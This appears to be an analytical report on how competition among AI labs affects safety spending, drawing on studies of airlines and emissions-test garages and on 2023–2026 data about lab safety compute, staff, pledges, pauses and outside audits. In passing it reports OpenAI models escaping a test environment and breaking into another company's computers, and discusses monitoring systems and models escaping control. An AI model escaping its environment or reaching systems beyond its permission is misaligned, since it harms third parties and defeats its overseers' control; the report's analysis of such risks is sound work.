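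Coming second in this field does scientists only modest harm. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the losers of such races received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. If that can make scientists hurry, a lab that expects to lose most of its market by coming second, or a government that expects to lose a war, may well feel more pressure.

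The consequences of rushing are less comparable. Other scientists later produced better versions of most of the poor structures, usually by running a new experiment, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, but the damage was mostly reparable. An AI company can also fix many faults after release, but not after criminals have copied the model or used it to cause a disaster. However, a serious failure would hurt the company far more than a poor structure hurts a biologist, so the company has a stronger reason to check its work. The figure of 0.7 standard deviations therefore can't be used to estimate how much safety an AI company would give up.

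### Airlines short of money

Competition can also reduce safety by reducing the profits that pay for it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers.

Rose measured the effect of low profit, which isn't the same as competition. For most of those years a federal board restricted competition on fares, and airlines competed on service instead. Rose explains elsewhere that people worried about safety when these restrictions ended, because airlines competing on price might spend less on things passengers can't easily see. But profits can also fall for reasons unrelated to competition. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, links the safety of American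 airlines to fuel prices, interest rates and other economic conditions, and thinks managers' decisions probably explain the link.

Later research suggests that airlines in worse financial shape are not always more dangerous. According to BYU, an American university, a study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. One explanation is that a company close to its target can still reach it by trimming costs, while a company far below has less reason to try and may be rethinking how it operates. An AI lab might similarly be most tempted to cut a test short when it is close to meeting a launch date or a revenue goal.

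Rose's results suggest that having fewer labs, as Dziuda proposes, could make the remaining ones safer by raising their profits, even if they raced just as hard. But a lab with generous investors can spend heavily on speed without running short of money, so low profits may explain little of what the richest labs do.

A crash also harms the airline itself. It kills the airline's customers and destroys its aircraft, and the company can expect lawsuits and fewer bookings. Airlines nevertheless had more accidents when money was short. An AI lab whose failures mostly harmed strangers would have less to lose from cutting corners on safety, so the airline evidence is more worrying for AI, though it doesn't show how much greater the risk would be.

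### Garages that compete to pass polluting cars

New York State requires cars to pass emissions tests, which licensed private garages carry out at a fixed price. The driver wants to pass, and the garage wants the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A mechanic can prevent a failure by erasing the car's stored fault codes just before the test, and the public bears most of the harm when a polluting car is approved.

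Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for the cars' model, age and mileage, they found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 7% of cars failed, one more competitor reduced failures by a little over 1%. Leniency increased with each competitor up to the sixth, but by a smaller amount each time.

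Garages that are close together might also learn tricks from each other or serve drivers with better cars. Several comparisons make these explanations less likely:

- City governments, universities and utilities run 442 facilities that test only their own vehicles. These have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other testers were nearby.
- Competition had a larger effect on cars made before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to get away with erasing fault codes.
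- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had little effect on their results.
- New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

Drivers wanted a lenient test and could go to a nearby rival if a garage didn't give them one. Because the state fixed the price, garages couldn't attract them with discounts. In Tsoy's model, competition for customers instead makes AI safer, because a customer such as a travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes. Drivers don't pay for the lung damage that exhaust causes, so they take their business to garages that let polluting cars pass.

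An AI lab that chooses and pays its own safety auditor is in much the same position as the driver. It wants a favorable report, it can hire someone else next year, and most of the harm from an inaccurate report could fall on other people. The auditor might face more pressure than a garage does, because there are only a few frontier labs and losing one could mean losing a large part of its business. But a disaster involving a model that an auditor had approved would attract attention, whereas nobody can trace smog to a particular garage. An auditor with a valuable reputation may therefore resist the pressure more than a garage would.

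Auditing inspectors doesn't fully stop them from being lenient. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits of testing facilities in 2010, revoking 66 licenses and suspending 109, but garages with more competitors still passed more cars. For AI, a regulator could assign auditors to labs and pay them from a fee charged to the whole industry, so that labs couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. If the regulator fixed auditors' prices but let labs choose among them, auditors could still win business by being lenient, as garages could in New York.

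The record of the government and university garages does not justify letting labs test themselves either. Those garages ignored nearby competitors because they had no customers to attract, but a lab testing its own model has a product to sell and rivals about to release theirs.

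## Measured spending on safety by companies and governments

Bennett and colleagues could measure the effect of competition because New York recorded 28 million emissions tests in the same way. AI companies keep no comparable public record of what they spend on safety. They have released a few figures for compute and fewer for staff, and outsiders have counted employees and publications as a substitute. These figures use different definitions, so they are hard to compare across companies or years.

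### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI that might be smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%.

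One of them said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and three times as much in each later year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives threefold annual growth for the company's compute spending. The pledge applied only to the original 100 units, so its share of all compute would have shrunk quickly:

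| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300 units) | Year 3 (900 units) | Year 4 (2,700 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise under any of these readings and still given the team less than 1% of its compute.

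daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%. On the most lenient reading, that was on schedule for the first year. But Kahn's sources describe more than a slow start. When the team asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused, and they closed the team long before the larger amounts would have come due. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, did speak publicly, writing after he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

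It is less clear that competition was the cause. Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as one would expect of a company hurrying to stay ahead of rivals. But five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to fire him and afterwards stopped directing the team. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more compute. An internal power struggle could therefore have left the team short of compute even if OpenAI had no competitors, although another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

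OpenAI's leaders also had a different view of which safety work to do. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing models under development more than theories about how to make future models safe. A figure for the Superalignment team alone would leave out that testing.

### Compute figures since the pledge

Anthropic released a snapshot of its own compute use in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between July 13 and 20. Research led by AI took about 12%. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose to track compute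 partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

The 6% is safety's share of research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. Gan's figure of at least 73% covers all compute except what serves paying customers. It therefore includes free users, so research's share of all compute is uncertain. Safety's share of all compute in July was about 4.4% if research took 73%, or 3% if research took half. Gan's simulated lab spends 5 of its 55 research units on safety, or 9%, so his baseline may overstate safety's share at real labs.

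Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. If safety work used 3% to 4.4% of that, it would have cost $300 million to $440 million. By comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023. The safety estimate is rough because the percentages come from one week in July, which may not have been typical. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down together.

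Financial accounts are a poor guide to safety spending. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development costs at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, a total that includes both safety and capability research. Six percent of that total would be about $580 million, but safety's share of spending may differ from its share of compute if safety researchers use fewer chips per person.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit of developing advanced AI responsibly, but this duty doesn't set a minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to make its safety spending look large to the public and small to investors, so any figure it chooses to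 release needs a definition that outsiders can check.

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the system would use another 2% of the company's total.

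OpenAI introduced the system after its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers. It also briefly paused some training, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety. An accident can therefore increase safety spending while the race continues, and a comparison that ignores the accident might wrongly attribute the increase to competition.

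### How the definition changes the share

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes alignment research, monitoring and security for the company's research systems as parts of one effort to strengthen safeguards. A lab that counts all three as safety will report a much higher share of spending on safety than a lab that counts only alignment research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of what a lab might disclose. Out of 100 units of compute, the lab uses 19 to serve customers, 2 for customer work that later feeds into training, and 4 to run classifiers, which are programs that check whether customers are misusing the models. Another 64 units go to capability research and 4 to research that barely affects capabilities, and 7 are idle.

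Suppose that 36 of the 64 units go to risky training and the system that monitors it. If monitoring adds 20%, as at OpenAI, then 30 units do the training and 6 do the monitoring. The lab can now calculate its safety share of compute in several ways:

| What counts as safety | Safety units | Out of | Safety share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that barely affects capabilities | 4 | All 100 units | 4% |
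| The same research | 4 | 68 research units | 6% |
| Research and misuse classifiers | 8 | All 100 units | 8% |
| Research, classifiers and monitoring | 14 | All 100 units | 14% |
| Research, classifiers and monitoring | 14 | 93 units in use | 15% |

The lab could honestly report any figure from 4% to 15% without changing how it uses its chips. Including security would probably change this table less than it would change a count of staff or money, because security depends more on engineers than on chips.

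The best definition of safety spending depends on what someone is worried about. Someone concerned about criminals should count misuse classifiers, which can stop a criminal from getting help with a weapon. But these classifiers don't help researchers learn how to control a more capable model, so someone concerned about losing control of future AI might leave them out.

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count all of it as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little, because a lab might relabel its projects to avoid a limit on capability research. They say that counting all of a lab's work as capability research would be simpler still, but would prevent the lab from spending its remaining compute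 on safety.

This rule is sensible for limiting speed, but it undercounts safety work because it leaves out useful research that also improves the product. A lab's own labels are likely to overcount it. If labs published both figures, the true amount would probably lie between them.

### Safety staff

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of how many people work on safety (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*; Olson, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives the total as about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), or 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

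Mentat criticizes the count for not defining a safety job. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff do very different work. The total number of employees also includes people such as salespeople and lawyers, so hiring more of them lowers a company's safety share of staff. Days after Olson's column, reports said OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, its safety share would almost halve.

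The 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 were only some of the company's safety researchers, so comparing them with its 200 safety staff in 2026 would overstate the growth in safety staff.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, used a more careful definition. The institute asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers worked mainly on technical safety, counting each person once, and asked them to separate the safety of current products from longer-term research. Five companies responded, but only Z.ai, a Chinese lab, gave a number. It reported at least ten people working on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions.

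OpenAI responded with a list of eight safety subteams and projects, while Anthropic and Meta named several teams. None gave a headcount. Competitors would learn very little from a single total, so commercial secrecy seems a weak reason to withhold it. The institute updates its index twice a year, so the companies could create a useful series within a few years by reporting their headcounts for each update.

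### Published research

Publications cover a longer period than any other measure. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 on. He had a language model classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else, then estimated how the safety share changed at each company. The share fell at Anthropic, the company best known for safety, but rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

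Part of Anthropic's decline probably comes from the way Finke collected the posts. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, and he missed more than a dozen of them. Most were from 2024 and 2025, so the omission could make a steady share look like a falling one. In a hypothetical case where he had found 50 recent posts, 20 of them about safety, adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share from 40% to 54%. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's capability teams may have started publishing more.

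Secrecy, by contrast, inflates safety's share of publications. Labs rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its best models, but they are more willing to publish safety research. If a lab completes 80 capability projects and 20 safety projects and publishes everything, 20% of its publications are about safety. If competition then leads it to keep 60 of the capability projects secret, the share rises to 50%, even though the lab is doing the same research. The rise at OpenAI could therefore reflect more competition rather than more safety work.

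Another problem with Google DeepMind's figures is that the company publishes many scientific papers that have little to do with its main AI models. These papers lower its safety share, but they are weak evidence of how it divides the resources it uses to compete in building advanced AI.

Finke's main criticism of his own method is that it weights every publication equally, so a short post counts as much as a year-long project. He considers the Future of Life Institute's index much better. But the index grades companies' practices, and a high grade doesn't necessarily mean high spending.

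### Government and philanthropic money

Governments pay for some safety work that companies might neglect. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies test AI models but also do other work, such as advising the government or developing standards. These were starting sums, so they are a poor guide to the institutes' current spending.

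The European Union's AI Office also enforces the union's AI law, so its spending on safety research is hard to separate from its spending on regulation. China's closest counterpart is a network of existing institutions, each with its own budget.

Philanthropic spending on safety is also hard to define. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, so the whole amount should not be counted as safety spending. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have directed roughly $336 million to AI safety since 2011.

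Anthropic's safety compute may therefore cost as much in one quarter as these two donors have given in 15 years. Donations can still be important because independent researchers can study problems that a lab would rather not publicize. Donations also make it harder to estimate how competition affects society's total safety spending. Donors might give more because they believe the race is making companies careless, and their money would then offset part of the companies' cuts.

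| Measure | Year | Figure | Definition | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promised compute | 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Public pledge, but open to several readings |
| Superalignment team's compute | 2023–2024 | 1–2% | Share that the team received | Low for the exact figure; six sources agree it was far below 20% |
| Anthropic's safety compute | July 2026 | 6% | Share of research and development compute | Medium; company's estimate for one week |
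| OpenAI's monitoring | August 2026 | 20% | Extra compute for the work it covers | Medium; company's figure, not a share of all compute |
| Safety staff at four labs | March 2026 | 3.4% | Share of all employees | Low; rough count with no clear definition |
| Z.ai's safety staff | 2026 | 10 or more | Technical staff working on product safety | Medium; company's own answer |
| Safety publications at three labs | 2016–2025 | Up at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, down at Anthropic | Share of titles about safety | Low as a guide to spending |
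| British institute | 2023 | £100 million | Initial government funding | High, but out of date |
| US institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Funding from Congress | High, but out of date |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | $25 billion | Commitment to health and AI resilience | High as a pledge, low as a measure of safety spending |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Since 2011 | $336 million | Donations for AI safety | Medium; depends on which grants count |

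### What would allow a before-and-after test

Competition rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so measuring its effect on safety spending would require several years of data from both before and after that date. None of the figures for compute or staff begins before 2023. Only Finke's count of OpenAI's posts comes close, but it averages about six posts a year, so one extra safety post can change a year's safety share by 17 percentage points. The count would be far too noisy to detect a modest effect even without the bias from secrecy.

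Dean and Larsen propose disclosures that would provide much better data. A lab would log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgment, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents such as financial filings, where a false statement can have legal consequences.

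They accept that a lab could still cheat, for example by moving capability work to another company's computers, but think strong audits could limit the error to about 6%. That should be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research, which uses about two thirds of compute in their example. If the 6% refers to all compute, though, the error could be larger than the 4% of compute that the same lab uses for research with little effect on capabilities. Audits to track safety spending would have to check that small category more closely.

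New disclosures would also start long after the race began, so labs would have to fill in the earlier years from their own records. Some of the information may still exist, since OpenAI was already setting quarterly compute budgets when it made its pledge. Labs would need to use one definition of safety compute for the whole period and publish amounts as well as shares, because safety compute can grow while its share of the total falls.

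Even a long series of data would not show how competition affects safety spending, because so much else has changed since 2022. Researchers could compare labs at times when competition increased more for some than for others. Suppose a company releases a much better programming model, and over the next few months the safety share of research compute falls from 12% to 9% at labs that earn most of their money from programmers and from 12% to 11% at other labs. Factors that affected both groups would explain one percentage point of the first group's drop, and competition would plausibly explain the other two.

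The same method might help separate the effects of commercial competition from those of competition between states. A new Chinese model threatens American labs' sales, but it may also alarm the American government. If labs with large military contracts cut their safety share more than other labs that lost as many customers to the new model, government pressure would be a likely reason.

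## Company and government decisions made under pressure from rivals

Large decisions usually come with an explanation, unlike most spending figures. When a lab drops a safety promise or delays a model, its executives often mention rivals. But blaming a competitor sounds better than admitting that a pause would cost too much money, so a decision is stronger evidence about the race when no other reason explains it equally well.

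### Promises to pause, with exceptions for rivals

Frontier labs publish safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

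The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy widened the exception. It said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and put the world at serious risk. OpenAI announced a similar exception in April 2025. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to admit publicly that it had done so and to stay more protective than the other developer.

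Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the danger would then be small. This is plausible for some dangers. For example, a criminal who can already get help with a weapon from one careless lab's model gains little from a second. But each model that might escape its makers' control adds a separate chance of disaster. If two unsafe models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 10% to 19%.

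In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Few executives have blamed rivals so directly for a weaker safety policy. Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to competition. It said it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the safeguards it had planned might be impossible for a single company to implement.

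OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed away from their pledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they neared a danger threshold, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it was likely to judge the changes harshly.

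The four competitors probably had a common reason for loosening the same promise. The race is an obvious possibility, and another is that their models had become much more capable. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger requires no sacrifice while that level is years away, so even a lab without rivals might have reconsidered as it got close. Such a lab would, however, have lost much less by keeping the promise.

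The same four companies also dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Competition between states may have influenced this more than competition between companies, since the customer is a government that wants an advantage over other governments, but the contracts also bring in revenue. Anthropic, however, gave up a Pentagon contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance when the department demanded unrestricted use of its model.

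Competition between states can also hold a lab back. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its Mythos model. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security and using an export-control directive, a tool for keeping technology out of foreign hands. The order may have made the world safer, but a government that mainly wanted to stop China from using the model would have done the same. The government later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

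### Calls for a slowdown

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each call applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once under identical terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to pause first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

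*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from 1,171 employees, followed in July 2026. It says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks for tools to slow frontier research, but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet.

Many of the signatories could set the pace of AI development themselves, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer. Their request for outside help is decent evidence that they felt constrained by rivals, but they may also have wanted credit for caution without giving anything up. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also signed, but added that labs should start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

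The chief executives went further on September 12, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction that evening but said the details still needed work.

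Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a serious safety incident at OpenAI had convinced him that a more capable model with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees.
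2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow AI development. The second step depends on American rivals and the third on China. Amodei also set a limit on the second step, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China.

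Altman attached fewer conditions. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from antitrust rules, before working on safety. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. He had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale is stronger evidence of commitment to safety than a social media post, although a company can have other reasons for the delay.

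It is hard to infer much from their agreement, because all of them had other motives for speaking up. Members of Congress wanted to crack down on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules it had no part in writing. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A leading lab has reason to favor a slowdown that keeps every lab in its current position. Labs that are behind may also want a slowdown if it holds back the leaders.

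David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. But even a sincere executive would refuse in a race where every company would prefer a joint slowdown but none gains from slowing alone.

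### Trump's reply and the White House Accord

President Trump pushed back against the slowdown plan within days, in a series of Truth Social posts in which he treated AI as a contest with a winner. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The administration had encouraged the labs to compete so that the country would keep its lead over China, and a slowdown would have reversed that policy.

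Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety commitments. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

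The accord and Trump's posts can be reconciled, because auditors and safety teams cost money but don't limit how fast labs may go. Gan's simulation suggests that labs keep racing without such a limit, so a government can agree to these measures and still try to beat China. All the main American labs agreed to the same steps, so none loses ground to another by complying, which may be why they signed. Political pressure before the elections could also explain the timing.

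The White House and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised it in his second essay. The hotline fits the same pattern because it doesn't require either country to slow down AI development.

### Anthropic's faster progress and its six-week delay

Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a combined index of test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

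The estimate has a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models are. The evidence is also limited mostly to tasks with clear right answers.

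METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. They tentatively estimate that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). On a simple reading, if Anthropic is going 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

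This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because most of the period METR measured came before his September essay, and he gave the acceleration as a reason for writing it. But it does show the competitive pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic and its rivals all used a tool that made them faster, and Anthropic would have fallen behind if it hadn't. A lab with no rivals might have used the tool just as eagerly, though, because better models would still bring in more money.

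Competition had a clearer effect on what the public could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is both a safety and a commercial one, because methods that would speed up the field would also help Anthropic's competitors.

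On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone beyond outside evaluators and slowed itself down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describe the steps:

- Anthropic put off the main training of its next models from November until January at the earliest. It is using the time, at least six weeks, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.
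- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches.
- It limited the use of one frontier model inside the company until it had done more testing.
- It will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for capability research.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay. If so, this is a better test than a pause after an accident, because the lab chose to lose time while its rivals carried on. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

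The real loss is smaller, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei expects it to recover some of the time, though far from all. The delay is also small compared with the acceleration. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and kept up METR's figure of 1.9 times the old pace for the other 46, it would still achieve about 1.7 times as much as in a full year at the old pace. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The difference may roughly indicate how much longer he thinks a lab can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

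Commercial reasons could also explain the delay. Anthropic had released its newest models on November 9, so it had new products to sell, and it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement. *AI* (2026), a newsletter post by Parekh, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the lower risk of disaster or thought the delay too short to matter. Either way, fear of shareholders looks like a weaker excuse for rushing than labs sometimes suggest, at least for a company that is ahead.

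Its rivals did not obviously follow. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

### Pauses after accidents and visits from assessors

OpenAI has also delayed work for safety, but after things had gone wrong. Heath reported that it briefly paused some training in 2026 after a safety incident. It also cancelled a release over safety problems. These cases show that a lab will sometimes stop despite competition. A careful manufacturer in any industry would do the same after a failure, since another one could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. An accident seems able to outweigh competitive pressure for a while, but this is less reassuring if the first serious accident is also the worst.

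Amodei argued that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it. A lab that did so would lose time to a pause without having had an accident, while a rival could keep working until it had one of its own. Accidents are therefore a poor way to slow a whole industry, even when one company learns from them.

Letting in outside assessors takes much less time. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. Both labs can remove confidential information from what the assessors publish, and OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication.

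METR has used its access to Anthropic to disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. It based this on what it expected from future models, so it did not fully accept METR's finding.

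An auditor that a lab chooses may go easy on it, as New York's garages did with polluting cars. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which removes one reason for leniency, but it still needs the company's permission to enter. The visits matter for the race mainly because a slowdown needs someone to check it. A lab is more likely to hold back if it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same. Amodei gives this as the purpose of his first step.

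### China's safety rules and the practice of its companies

An American lab that worries about China usually assumes that Chinese developers are less careful. The Future of Life Institute's grades, which a panel of seven experts assigned to nine companies in 2026, give that some support:

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Full safety framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
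| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | No |

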